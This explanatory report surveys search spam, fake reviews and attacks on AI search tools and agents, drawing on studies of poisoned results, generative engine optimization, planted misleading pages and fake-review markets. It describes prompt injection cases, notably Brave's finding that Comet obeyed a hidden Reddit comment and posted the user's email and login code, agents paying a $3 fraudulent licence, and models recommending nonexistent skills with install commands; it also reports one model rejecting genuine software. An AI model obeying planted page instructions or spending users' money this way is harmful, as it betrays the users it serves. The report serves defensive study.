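The botnet averaged 695 active sites and included 1,497 different sites over the whole period, while email spam botnets used tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. The operator seldom had to replace sites because owners rarely cleaned them. When the researchers warned nearly 70 owners, only seven removed the code.

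Even a botnet of this size could outpace Google. The researchers had earlier data from a program that checked Google's results for trending searches every four hours. During the botnet's busiest ten days, in April 2011, its poisoned results for those searches nearly tripled within 24 hours of their first appearance, from 374 to 1,089. Google took more than 48 hours to start counteracting them. On April 24 the botnet produced 69% of the poisoned results the program found. Panda was two months old by then, but the operator was relying on the reputations of established sites.

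### Demotion, seizure and lost income

In *Search + Seizure* (2014), Wang, Der and colleagues tested which countermeasures hurt sellers of counterfeit luxury goods. They searched Google daily for eight months, using 100 phrases for each of 16 brands or product types. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, which led to about 27,000 "doorway" sites that sent visitors on to 7,484 shops. More than half of those results came from 52 campaigns.

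To estimate sales, the researchers placed test orders and compared the order numbers. If a shop issued number 500 one week and number 600 the next, customers had started about 100 orders in between. Some would have given up before paying, so this method gives an upper limit on sales.

Orders generally rose and fell with a campaign's visibility on Google. The campaign with the most doorways lost most of its search positions in December 2013. Its orders soon slowed, and its shops later stopped processing purchases. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the doorways or the operators had stopped promoting them. Another campaign almost vanished from the top ten results in March 2014 but kept hundreds of places in the top 100, and its orders stayed steady. Demotion may therefore have to push spam well beyond the first page of results to have much effect.

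Google also put a warning on results from hacked sites, but only 2.5% of the poisoned results carried it. Doorways stayed in the results for 13 to 32 days on average before the warning appeared. Google usually labeled only a site's home page, but the spam was often on other pages.

Brand owners went to court to seize the shops' domain names. Two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but these included only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study. The seized shops had been visible for roughly seven to ten weeks on average before they were seized. After 187 of the 290 seizures, the operators pointed their doorways at a new shop. They did this on average within 7 days for one firm's seizures and 15 days for the other's, and one campaign did it in less than 24 hours.

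The costs explain the quick recovery. A new domain cost a few dollars, while the legal process to seize it could cost 50 to 100 times as much. One shop made about one sale per 151 visits. A counterfeit handbag sold for about $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. At that sales rate, a visit was worth up to $1.50 on average before shipping and fees, so a replacement domain would pay for itself after a handful of visits.

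Demoting spam pages in search results does more damage because it takes away their visitors, but it can also push spammers to other methods. Du, Yang and colleagues (2016) found in *The Ever-changing Labyrinth* that search engines had made traditional campaigns more expensive, and that some operators had switched to cheap domains and rarely searched phrases.

The botnet described in *Juice* declined most when its operator lost a source of income. Until the summer of 2011, it sent most of its visitors to fake antivirus programs, which report invented infections and charge to remove them. The FBI then took action against that trade, and from July very few of the botnet's search results redirected anyone. The operator tried pirated software, paid clicks and other schemes, but never returned to the earlier level of activity. Investigators also targeted payments to fight email spam.

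This is one operator's history, and something else could have changed that summer. The operator also switched to different search terms in September, so the researchers, who monitored trending searches, would have missed much of the later activity. The drop in July and August is stronger evidence because it came before that switch. Wang, Der and colleagues found that three banks processed the payments for all the counterfeit goods they bought, which suggests a similar weak point, but they did not test it.

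### The cost to honest newcomers

Signals that are slow to earn also hold back new sites. In the five-page example, the honest hotel page gets the same TrustRank as spam because nobody has linked to it yet. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites in AltaVista's index also had no links from other sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this a minor problem, since PageRank already placed those sites at the bottom. TrustRank therefore did little extra harm to new sites, which ranked badly under either method.

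Human vetting adds its own bias. When Gyöngyi and colleagues assembled their test sample, they left out 43 sites they couldn't evaluate, mainly East Asian ones without an English translation. A search engine whose reviewers read only a few languages would give sites in other languages fewer chances to become seeds.

The later measures also hurt honest people. Nofollow removed the ranking value of links from helpful commenters as well as spammers. Until 2016, Google updated Penguin's results only occasionally, so a site owner who had hired a careless marketing firm could remove the bad links and still wait more than a year to recover.

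A new site has its best chance of ranking in rare searches, where few established pages compete. Some of the spammers in Du and colleagues' study had moved to such searches.

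## How pages get chosen by AI search tools

An AI search tool connects a language model to a search engine and answers a question in a few paragraphs, usually with links to some of the pages it used. Someone who wants to influence the answer must still get a page past the search engine's spam defenses. The model then chooses which results to read and which claims to repeat, choices that people using an ordinary search engine make themselves.

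### From a question to an answer

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten popular tools and found that they work in three phases: understanding the question, retrieving pages and summarizing them. Suppose a user asks which hotel in Lisbon would suit a family with a baby. The model first decides whether to search. If it searches, it usually rewrites the question as one or more queries, such as "quiet family hotels Lisbon" and "Lisbon hotels with cots".

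Software sends these queries to an outside search engine or to the company's own index. Each query returns a ranked list of results, each with an address, a title and a short summary called a snippet. Many tools then score the results again for relevance. The tool opens some of the pages and adds their extracted text to the model's context. An agent can also search again before it writes the answer, perhaps to check whether one of the hotels is next to a nightclub.

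A planted page can enter an AI search tool's context at several points. Search engines often take snippets from descriptions that the site's owner wrote, so a snippet can bring in a false claim even if the tool never opens the page. If the tool opens the page, the rest of its text enters the context too. A page that ranks too low for the original question may rank well for a narrower follow-up query, because fewer pages cover the narrower topic.

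AI tools reach parts of the web that ordinary searchers seldom see. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI tools with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Of all the domains returned, 37% appeared only in the AI tools' answers. The researchers think this is because the tools break questions into smaller queries. Some of those domains may have been on Google's or Bing's second page, since the comparison covered only the first. All the AI tools except ChatGPT also tended to cite less popular sites than Google did.

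The AI answers cited 4.3 pages on average, while a page of ordinary results listed 10.3. A tool may read pages that it doesn't cite, but a shorter list still gives one bad source more influence over what the user sees.

### Topics with no competing pages

A new page on most subjects has to compete with established pages, but on an obscure subject it may be the only relevant result. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, used this to get false statements into AI answers. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes writing an article on a little-visited personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place.

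Germain spent about 20 minutes making a ranking based on a contest that did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking's claim to people who asked about the subject. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Google's AI Overview also repeated a story Germain had invented about hula-hooping traffic officers.

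The experiment shows that three widely used tools relied on a single unsupported page when the web held nothing else on the subject. It doesn't measure how often a false page succeeds when other pages cover the same subject. Gizmodo noted that Google's data showed no measurable search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists. In the earlier model of an attacker's return, the chance of selection was close to one, but the number of relevant tasks was close to zero. Someone who wanted to make money this way would need a subject that people ask about and that few good pages cover.

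A few competing pages may have been enough to stop a copycat. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article claiming the title, but the AI tool she was trying to influence still named Germain. Germain told Scientific American that the main reason was probably that the BBC's story and several blog posts had repeated the original claim, even though the BBC story said it was false.

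The answers later changed. When Gizmodo asked Google a similar question, the AI Overview replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT, when questioned further, traced the claim to a misleading or humorous source. The companies may have fixed something, but the news coverage had also given the tools better pages to draw on.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more controlled version of this experiment. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine public platforms that AI tools often cite, such as blogging and video sites. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a widely discussed subject. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognize their material in an answer. For a week they asked ten AI tools about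 the three topics.

Eight of the ten tools cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. The table includes each tool only from the day it first cited an article on the topic.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Later answers with a citation | Later answers with a distinctive phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 | 19% | 4% |

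Each row covers a different set of tools, but two tools appear in both the top and bottom rows. Perplexity's citation rate was 11% on the familiar subject and 37% in the other row. For Wenxin, the Chinese search company Baidu's assistant, the rates were 13% and 64%. This supports the idea that existing pages crowd out a new one, but the researchers used only one topic of each kind. The invented product also did much worse than the invented concept, although neither had any earlier coverage, so a lack of competition is only part of the explanation.

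Where a page was published also mattered. In a separate test, posts on the researchers' self-hosted blog went uncited for a week, even after they had published 40 of them. AI search tools picked up Germain's site within a day. His site already existed and belonged to a working journalist, which may have helped, but the tests also differed in topic and timing. A page can benefit from the standing of a platform that a tool already favors, much as spammers once benefited from the standing of university sites they had hacked.

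Many of those platforms are open to anyone. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. They also paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, at about $1.08 each, and one AI tool cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services work.

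### Old spam and new tools

Germain's sources in the search industry said that the tricks now working on AI tools would no longer work on an ordinary search engine. Chen, Hong and colleagues instead tested AI tools on spam that had already worked on a search engine. They collected 1,000 pages that had reached Google's top 50 results through established spam techniques: link farms, keyword stuffing, cloaking, redirection from hacked sites, and mixing copied text with illicit promotions. They then ran the matching searches three times on each of nine AI tools.

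The tools left 99.78% of the pages out of their answers, and keyword stuffing never worked. Of every 1,000 attempts, the tool did not search in about 157. In the other 843, it retrieved the page only about 15 times and cited it in roughly two of those.

This is good evidence that old spam does not transfer easily to AI tools, but it exaggerates how much better those tools are at resisting spam. The researchers chose pages that had succeeded on Google, then tested them on tools that often use other search services. A different ordinary search engine would also have missed many of them. A page in 40th place counted as a success on Google, but it would rarely reach a tool that reads only the first ten results. Some of the early rejections were refusals to search for illegal goods, which do not protect someone looking for a hotel.

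Chen, Hong and colleagues also used old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, both from 2024. In another experiment, they built 450 websites to test techniques designed for AI tools, and the most effective techniques doubled the success rate of an ordinary page. A tool's resistance to spam written for older search engines is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle pages written for AI tools.

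### How many bad pages the tools encounter

Search results also include unreliable pages that nobody aimed at an AI tool. For *SAFESEARCH* (2026), Dong, Guo and colleagues collected top results for a large sample of realistic questions. They judged that 380 of the 8,933 results (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly untrustworthy sites. Content farms publish shallow articles in bulk to earn advertising money.

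If such pages were spread evenly, an agent reading five results would encounter at least one in about a fifth of its searches. In practice they probably cluster around certain subjects, so most searches would return none and some would return several. Most of these pages exist to attract advertising and were probably not written with AI agents in mind, but they can still mislead an agent. When the researchers asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without search, its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases. On inspection, the changed answers were often more accepting of risky or unproven treatments.

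Sites that security companies consider dangerous are much rarer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues used VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of 97 security companies, to check 125,555 domains from their comparison. At least two companies had flagged 439 of the domains, or about 0.35%. The rate for individual AI tools ranged from 0.23% to 0.34%, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing.

AI search therefore looks about as safe as ordinary search by this measure, although one might have expected the AI tools to do better because they select so few sources. The figures count domains rather than answers, so they don't give a user's chance of being harmed. VirusTotal looks for threats such as malware and phishing, so a site with a false hotel review or instructions for an AI agent could pass every check.

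### What models do with a page they have retrieved

Several experiments skip the search step and give the model a malicious page directly. They measure how easily a page misleads a model that is already reading it, so their success rates are much higher than an attacker could expect on the open web.

Dong and colleagues wrote 300 test cases in which an ordinary question returned real search results plus one page the researchers had generated. The generated pages contained misinformation, biased claims, advertising, harmful advice or planted instructions. They misled an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini in 90.5% of runs when software passed it the results of one search. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could run up to three searches of its own, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" setup that planned and reviewed its searches.

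Most of that improvement seems to come from reading more pages. When the researchers forced the model to make a fixed number of searches, the rate fell from 50% with three searches to 37% with nine. But the test favors extra searching because the bad page appeared only in the results of the first search. Extra searches would lower the rate less if the attacker's page also appeared in the results of follow-up queries.

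The 90.5% figure also needs care because the researchers kept only test cases that had already misled a small model. Some newer models did far better. An agent using GPT-5 with search tools followed none of the planted instructions, though other kinds of bad page still misled it. Misinformation was the most successful kind of bad page overall. A written warning about unreliable sites barely helped, while a separate filter caught 44% of the bad pages and cut successful attacks by about half.

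In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced one or three of the top search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. They counted an attack as successful if the model recommended that product or service.

The study assumes that the attacker's pages already appear in the search results. Under that assumption, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. If, for illustration, those pages appeared in only one in a hundred relevant searches, a model with a 31.4% rate would recommend the product in about 0.3% of all relevant searches. The 0% result is based on 264 attempts, so the true rate could still be around 1%.

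The results also varied with the kind of deception.

| What the planted pages contained | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% |
| Hidden false statements | 2.4% |
| A false claim only in the search snippet | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An apparent authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

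Hidden instructions, the main subject of the web searches described earlier, almost never worked. Models accepted false evidence far more often, which fits the earlier point that a model trained to ignore commands may still treat a false claim as true.

For Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 39% with one planted page to 77% with three that seemed independent. Extra copies of the same page made almost no difference, and neither did a page's position in the results the model received. Counting how many pages agree is therefore a weak safeguard unless the tool also checks whether they share an owner or original source.

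A model that resists planted content on average can also have a serious weakness. GPT-5.4 mini made the planted recommendation in only 0.8% of the main tests. The researchers then asked it to recommend "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities, with three planted pages in the results. In all ten cases, it recommended a skill that did not exist and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the fake skills, but it also gave no useful answer in ten matching cases with no planted pages. In eight of those, it rejected OpenClaw, the genuine agent software that the questions were about.

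### Two scams that targeted agents

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that used search promotion to bring AI agents to fraudulent sites. In each case the attacker owned the site and so controlled both the text search engines read and the text an agent would receive.

One site posed as documentation for a software library that the attacker had invented. On it, the attacker told visitors that they needed a $3 developer license to fix an error, and repeated this to AI agents in hidden text and structured data. The attacker also filled the site with search terms for the library. Few other pages would compete for the invented name, but developers had little reason to search for it. The attacker's ten code repositories linked to this site and similar ones, and may have been meant to give developers a reason to look for the library.

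The second site imitated a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first. The attack would succeed if an agent sent a user to a fake login page, even if the agent had no access to money.

Zscaler tested both sites with 26 models. For the license scam, it gave an agent browsing and payment tools, set no spending limit and used no real money. Four models made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spending limit would have reduced the possible loss, but many limits would still have allowed a $3 charge. If the agent had needed approval for each new payee, the user could have stopped the charge.

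Zscaler tested the imitation site by giving the models pages and asking which ones they trusted. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared alongside sources other than the genuine site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the genuine site was included. A tool would recreate that safer condition by looking up a company's known address before judging a page.

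Zscaler's report does not show that any agent's user lost money. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the license site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site charged, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier scams. Some summaries still present the payments as proof of successful attacks. Zscaler sells protection against such sites and says its products detect them.

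### When optimization becomes manipulation

Most people who try to influence AI answers are promoting ordinary businesses. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping pages so that AI answers cite or recommend them. It ranges from writing clearer descriptions to paying for hundreds of disguised advertisements.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced one such paid network on three Chinese publishing platforms. They ordered two articles for a fictitious company, then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients. They found 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. The accounts often posed as news outlets or experts, but the median one on Bilibili, where the search began, had nine followers. Such an account can reach many people only if search engines and AI assistants find its articles.

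In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in categories that the network was promoting. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%. Also counting every page that named the client raised it to 20%, but that figure includes genuine coverage. These shares don't describe AI answers in general, because the researchers asked about subjects where the network was active.

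The evidence that the articles changed the recommendations is weaker. In a second set of questions, eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%. Clients that published more were not named more often. In the first set, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% otherwise, but a well-known client would produce the same pattern without any paid articles. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer program provided clearer evidence by showing a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days.

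Researchers have struggled to say which of these practices are illegitimate. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) points out that models favor text that closely matches the user's question. A shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may therefore be recommended to someone searching for exactly that, even if the claim is false. Traditional SEO treats matching a page to likely searches as good practice, so someone would have to determine whether the shop's claim is true before calling this an attack.

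*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of changing a product description so that a model ranks it higher. It classes ten of them as "white-hat" rewriting, such as adding statistics, quotations or a more authoritative tone. The six most effective rewrites moved a product up by an average of roughly one place in a list of ten. They worked better than attacks that used the ranking model's internal workings to find persuasive strings of text, at least when the attacker didn't know the exact instructions given to the model. The main ranking model had only 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in commercial tools.

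The "white-hat" label describes the technique and the access it requires, not whether an added statistic is true, which would matter more to a buyer. Edited descriptions are also hard to detect by style. A second model could generally tell them from the originals, but when the researchers set it to mistakenly flag only 6% of the originals, several of the strongest rewrites kept most of their gain.

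Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, argue that optimization and manipulation work the same way but differ in intent. Their defense trains the re-ranking step to rank rewritten pages lower and gives the answering model written guidance on using sources. The defense cut the average success rate of seven rewriting methods from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the model kept using 94.12% of the ordinary evidence.

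Those results show that a search company could suppress this kind of rewriting, but it isn't clear that it should. The rewritten pages in the study keep the facts of the originals, and no filter can determine an author's intent from the text. The same system could therefore demote an honest hotel page written by a good copywriter. Link-based ranking caused the same problem for new sites.

False claims, undisclosed payment and fake independence are better grounds for a penalty, because each can mislead a user whatever the writing style. Fake independence is also a large part of why the planted pages in the endorsement study were persuasive. It is seldom detectable from a single article but can be detected by comparing groups of accounts. In the Chinese network, accounts that promoted the same client on Bilibili did so in the same weeks about twice as often as chance would predict. Platforms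 can see such patterns more easily than an AI tool that reads one page at a time.

Google changed its spam policy in May 2026. In the October tests, its AI Overviews still named the Chinese network's clients in 59% of answers, and its AI Mode did so in 57%. The network's articles and copies of them made up 3% of the pages cited by AI Overviews and 5% of those cited by AI Mode. Without matching figures from before May, these numbers can't show whether enforcement has had any effect.

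Chinese law requires advertisements to be identifiable. After the March broadcast, China's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and it later named malicious GEO as one of the targets. Tang and colleagues found that ranked lists, which the broadcast had used as its example, fell from 50% of the promotional articles on the network's main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Articles disguised as answers to buyers' questions rose from 14% to 22%. The timing suggests that the network was responding to the publicity, though its clients may have begun asking for different articles. The number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast.

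## Reviews, comments and product listings

An attacker who posts a review on a large booking site benefits from the site's reputation and doesn't need to get their own page ranked. Nofollow tags don't protect against this, because they affect only the links in a comment, and an agent may act on the comment's text.

A site's operator decides who can post, what posting costs and how long a post stays up. Users wrote only 1.8% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, though the archive misses much of what people post on large platforms. Fake reviews written for human readers are much more common, and economists have studied how the cost of posting affects them.

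### The price of a fake hotel review

In 2011 anyone with an email address could review a hotel on the travel site TripAdvisor. The booking site Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. A fake review therefore cost almost nothing on TripAdvisor but the price of a night's stay on Expedia, where the credit card payment also identified the reviewer to the site. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used this difference to detect manipulation without deciding whether any particular review was fake.

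The researchers collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized US cities. The average hotel scored 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but TripAdvisor may simply attract harsher critics. The researchers therefore also compared hotels with and without a close competitor. They expected more fake bad reviews where two hotels were within 500 meters of each other, because a hotel gains from such a review mainly when travelers might switch between the two.

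The study subtracted each hotel's share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from its share on TripAdvisor. It then compared this gap for hotels with and without a neighbor, adjusting for city, age, class and type of location. Having a neighbor widened the gap by 1.9 percentage points, compared with an average share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor of 25%. There would be no such difference if TripAdvisor's users were equally harsh toward all hotels. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 3.8 points.

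The type of neighbor provides stronger evidence. An owner of 40 hotels who fakes a review helps one of them but risks the reputation of all 40, while a small owner has less to lose. When an executive at one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. Compared with isolated hotels, those next to an independent hotel with a small owner had a gap 4.7 points wider, or about six extra bad reviews out of 120. The gap was only about 0.4 points wider where the neighbors included a chain hotel with a large owner and no independent hotels.

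Differences in taste probably don't explain this pattern, because few travelers know who owns the hotel next door. Mayzlin and colleagues also found that independent hotels with small owners had more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, about seven more for a typical hotel. That result is weaker, because TripAdvisor's users may like such hotels more, and the estimates fell by about half when the researchers adjusted for hotel characteristics.

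The study measures only differences between hotels, so it can't show how many reviews were fake in total. Neither site changed its posting rule, so the study also doesn't directly show what happens when a site starts to require a purchase. But it is good evidence that hotels' motives affect ratings more where posting is free. It also suggests that the risk of punishment matters, not just the price, since large owners could post for free too but apparently posted far fewer fake reviews.

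Requiring a booking probably also reduces the number of honest reviews. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and 42 on Expedia. TripAdvisor's focus on reviews explains part of this difference, but Expedia also turned away honest guests who had booked elsewhere.

### How sellers buy verified reviews

Amazon marks a review as a "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied sellers who get this label by paying for the reviewer's purchase. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. In 2020 the team found about 23 active groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and received 568 new requests a day, though some people and requests appeared in several groups.

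The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and then receives a refund through PayPal. Sellers usually ask reviewers to wait about ten days before posting and encourage detailed reviews with photos. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller pays the reviewer about $27.40 to cover the price, sales tax and PayPal's fee. Amazon takes an 8% commission on the sale and passes on the remaining $23. After counting the cost of making the product, the seller has spent a net $19.40 or so on the review. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in two or three extra sales, ignoring any penalty.

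Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews for the roughly 1,500 products in the study. Deleting a review took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53. The median campaign to recruit reviewers lasted six days, so most sellers had finished long before Amazon acted. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled after recruiting began, and sales rose. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and largely kept those positions for at least two months after recruiting ended. Fake reviews can therefore influence an agent that never reads them, if it considers only the first few results.

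A large purge of reviews in March 2020 shows what faster deletion might do. Products whose sellers began recruiting around that time gained few reviews, and their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of products whose sellers recruited at other times improved by about 16%. The first group had only 74 products, which were older and had lower recent ratings, although the researchers used matching to reduce such differences. If the comparison is sound, quick deletion can remove most of the benefit that sellers pay for.

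After sellers stopped recruiting, the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, that share passed 20% within two months. An agent that compared recent reviews with older ones might notice the increase, but only after other customers had bought a bad product.

### What a verified purchase proves

Amazon's "verified purchase" label shows that someone paid for the product, but the buyer may have been reimbursed or may not have kept it. The label appeared on 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted and 96% of those it left up. If Amazon was mostly deleting the right reviews, the label is almost useless for recognizing this kind of fake.

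The label gives better protection against attacks on competitors. A seller who wants a verified bad review of a rival's $25 product pays the full $27.40, and Amazon passes the proceeds to the rival. Customers put off by the review may also buy from a third seller instead. He et al. therefore expected few fake negative reviews on Amazon, although they did not measure them. Expedia's rule has the same weakness and strength. A hotel owner who books a room in their own hotel gets most of the money back, but one who books at a competitor's does not.

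A purchase requirement is less of an obstacle to someone planting an instruction for AI agents than to someone trying to change a rating. Six extra bad reviews out of 120 lower a hotel's average rating by only about a tenth of a star, so a seller who wants to change a rating needs many reviews, while an instruction might work with just one. The cost of a single purchase would deter a prankster, but not someone who expects to gain thousands of dollars. Verifying the purchase also doesn't check what the review says.

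Reviewers shared between products are a better clue. A researcher interviewed by Nautilus explained that sellers have to buy fake reviews from a relatively small group of people, so their products have an unusual number of reviewers in common. This pattern can identify those products with high accuracy, though Amazon is better placed to see it than an agent is.

### Fines for fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against fake reviews in August 2024. The rule bans reviews by people who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, and reviews by people who never used the product (FTC, 2024). It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which covers the trade on Facebook. Businesses that knowingly break the rule face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

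Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum penalty would add about $53 to the $19.40 cost of the review in the example. The real chance is unknown and may be lower for many sellers. The rule took effect in October 2024. Inside Privacy reported that the first public enforcement step came in December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. The law firm Nelson Mullins describes two cases that followed in 2026. One was a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed for children's growth, over alleged fake and paid reviews. The other was a lawsuit against Premium Home Service, an Illinois business that allegedly invented company names and customers. The FTC says the business used made-up five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers.

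Sellers abroad are harder to punish. He et al. found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of their products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. The FTC has withdrawn its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tools included one for consumer reviews (DLA Piper, 2025).

The rule also bars shops that hide bad reviews from presenting the remaining ones as most or all of those submitted. An agent cannot read reviews that a shop has removed. In November 2026 the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle a range of FTC claims, including one that it suppressed negative reviews, according to Newsroom America.

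### A forum comment that controlled a browser

A comment can do more damage when the agent reading it has access to the user's accounts. In July 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave found that the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser would obey instructions in a Reddit comment. The attacker only needed to be able to post in the thread. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a test in which the comment was behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it.

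In the test, the user opened the thread and asked Comet to summarize it. Comet gave part of the page to its model without separating the comments from the user's request. The model followed the hidden instructions and used the user's logged-in accounts to obtain their email address and a one-time login code, then posted both in a reply in the thread. An attacker who read the reply could take over the user's Perplexity account.

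Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another, but this protection didn't help because the assistant could visit each site with the user's own access. Chaikin and Sahib recommend requiring the user's approval for sensitive actions and giving agents as few permissions as possible. Summarizing a thread, for example, doesn't require access to a mailbox.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete. The flaw appeared to be gone by August 13, and Brave published its findings a week later. After further tests, Brave added that the flaw was still not fully fixed and that it had reported it to Perplexity again. Brave did not describe what Perplexity had changed. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed that web content could also give Comet instructions through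 screenshots.

Brave staged the attack as a demonstration and reported no victims. It was developing a competing AI assistant, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison, though Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. A real attacker would have had to wait for a Comet user to summarize the thread containing the attack while logged in to the accounts it targeted.

### Misleading product listings

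Sellers write their own product descriptions, so they can mislead a shopping agent without posting a review. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much one dishonest seller page could change an agent's recommendations. The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, such as baby monitors and office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping tool to collect candidate products and related web pages. Another model listed each user's firm requirements and preferences, and the researchers checked a sample of these lists by hand.

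For each request, the researchers chose three products that were not the best match and promoted them one at a time. Each time, they changed one page from the product's seller and left the other pages truthful. Some versions claimed a feature the product lacked, while others left out a limitation or posed as an independent buyer's guide. As a control, the researchers rewrote the page in the same format but kept the important limitation and added no false claims.

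The table gives the share of runs in which the promoted product reached the agent's top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of misleading page. In the last column, the agent had to list the evidence for and against important claims before ranking the products.

| Model | Truthful page | Misleading page | Misleading page, with evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
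| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, went from 4.6% to 72.6%. With a misleading page, the three models in the table made a first choice that failed at least one of the user's firm requirements in 76% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% to 41% with the truthful page. A shopper who looked at all three recommendations would have been better protected, because the rate at which the top three included one of the best products fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

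Telling the models to disregard instructions in the pages barely helped. The promoted product's rate fell by 2.2 points for Gemma and 0.5 for Devstral, but rose by 3 for Qwen. Most of the misleading pages relied on false or selective evidence, which this warning doesn't address. The evidence check worked better because it made the models compare the seller's claims with other pages. Even when Gemma identified the promoted product's shortcoming, though, it put the product in its top three 58.6% of the time.

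Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, ran a similar test with stored Amazon search results from 15 product categories. They gave each model ten products at a time and added promotional text to the last one, which otherwise had almost no chance of ranking high. With the most effective kind of text, that product came first in 80.3% of trials on average. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all from 2024 or 2025.

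### From stored pages to real shops

Both teams gave the models a fixed set of products. In a real shop, many products with poor sales records would rank too low in the search results for the agent to see them.

Sellers can usually edit their own product descriptions easily, so it is realistic to assume that they can change that text. The assumption is less realistic for reviews. Jin and colleagues could attach text resembling a review directly to a product, whereas a seller on Amazon would have to pay for a purchase and hope that the review stayed up. Jin and colleagues could also adjust their text using rankings from the model they were testing, but a real seller may not know which assistant a customer uses.

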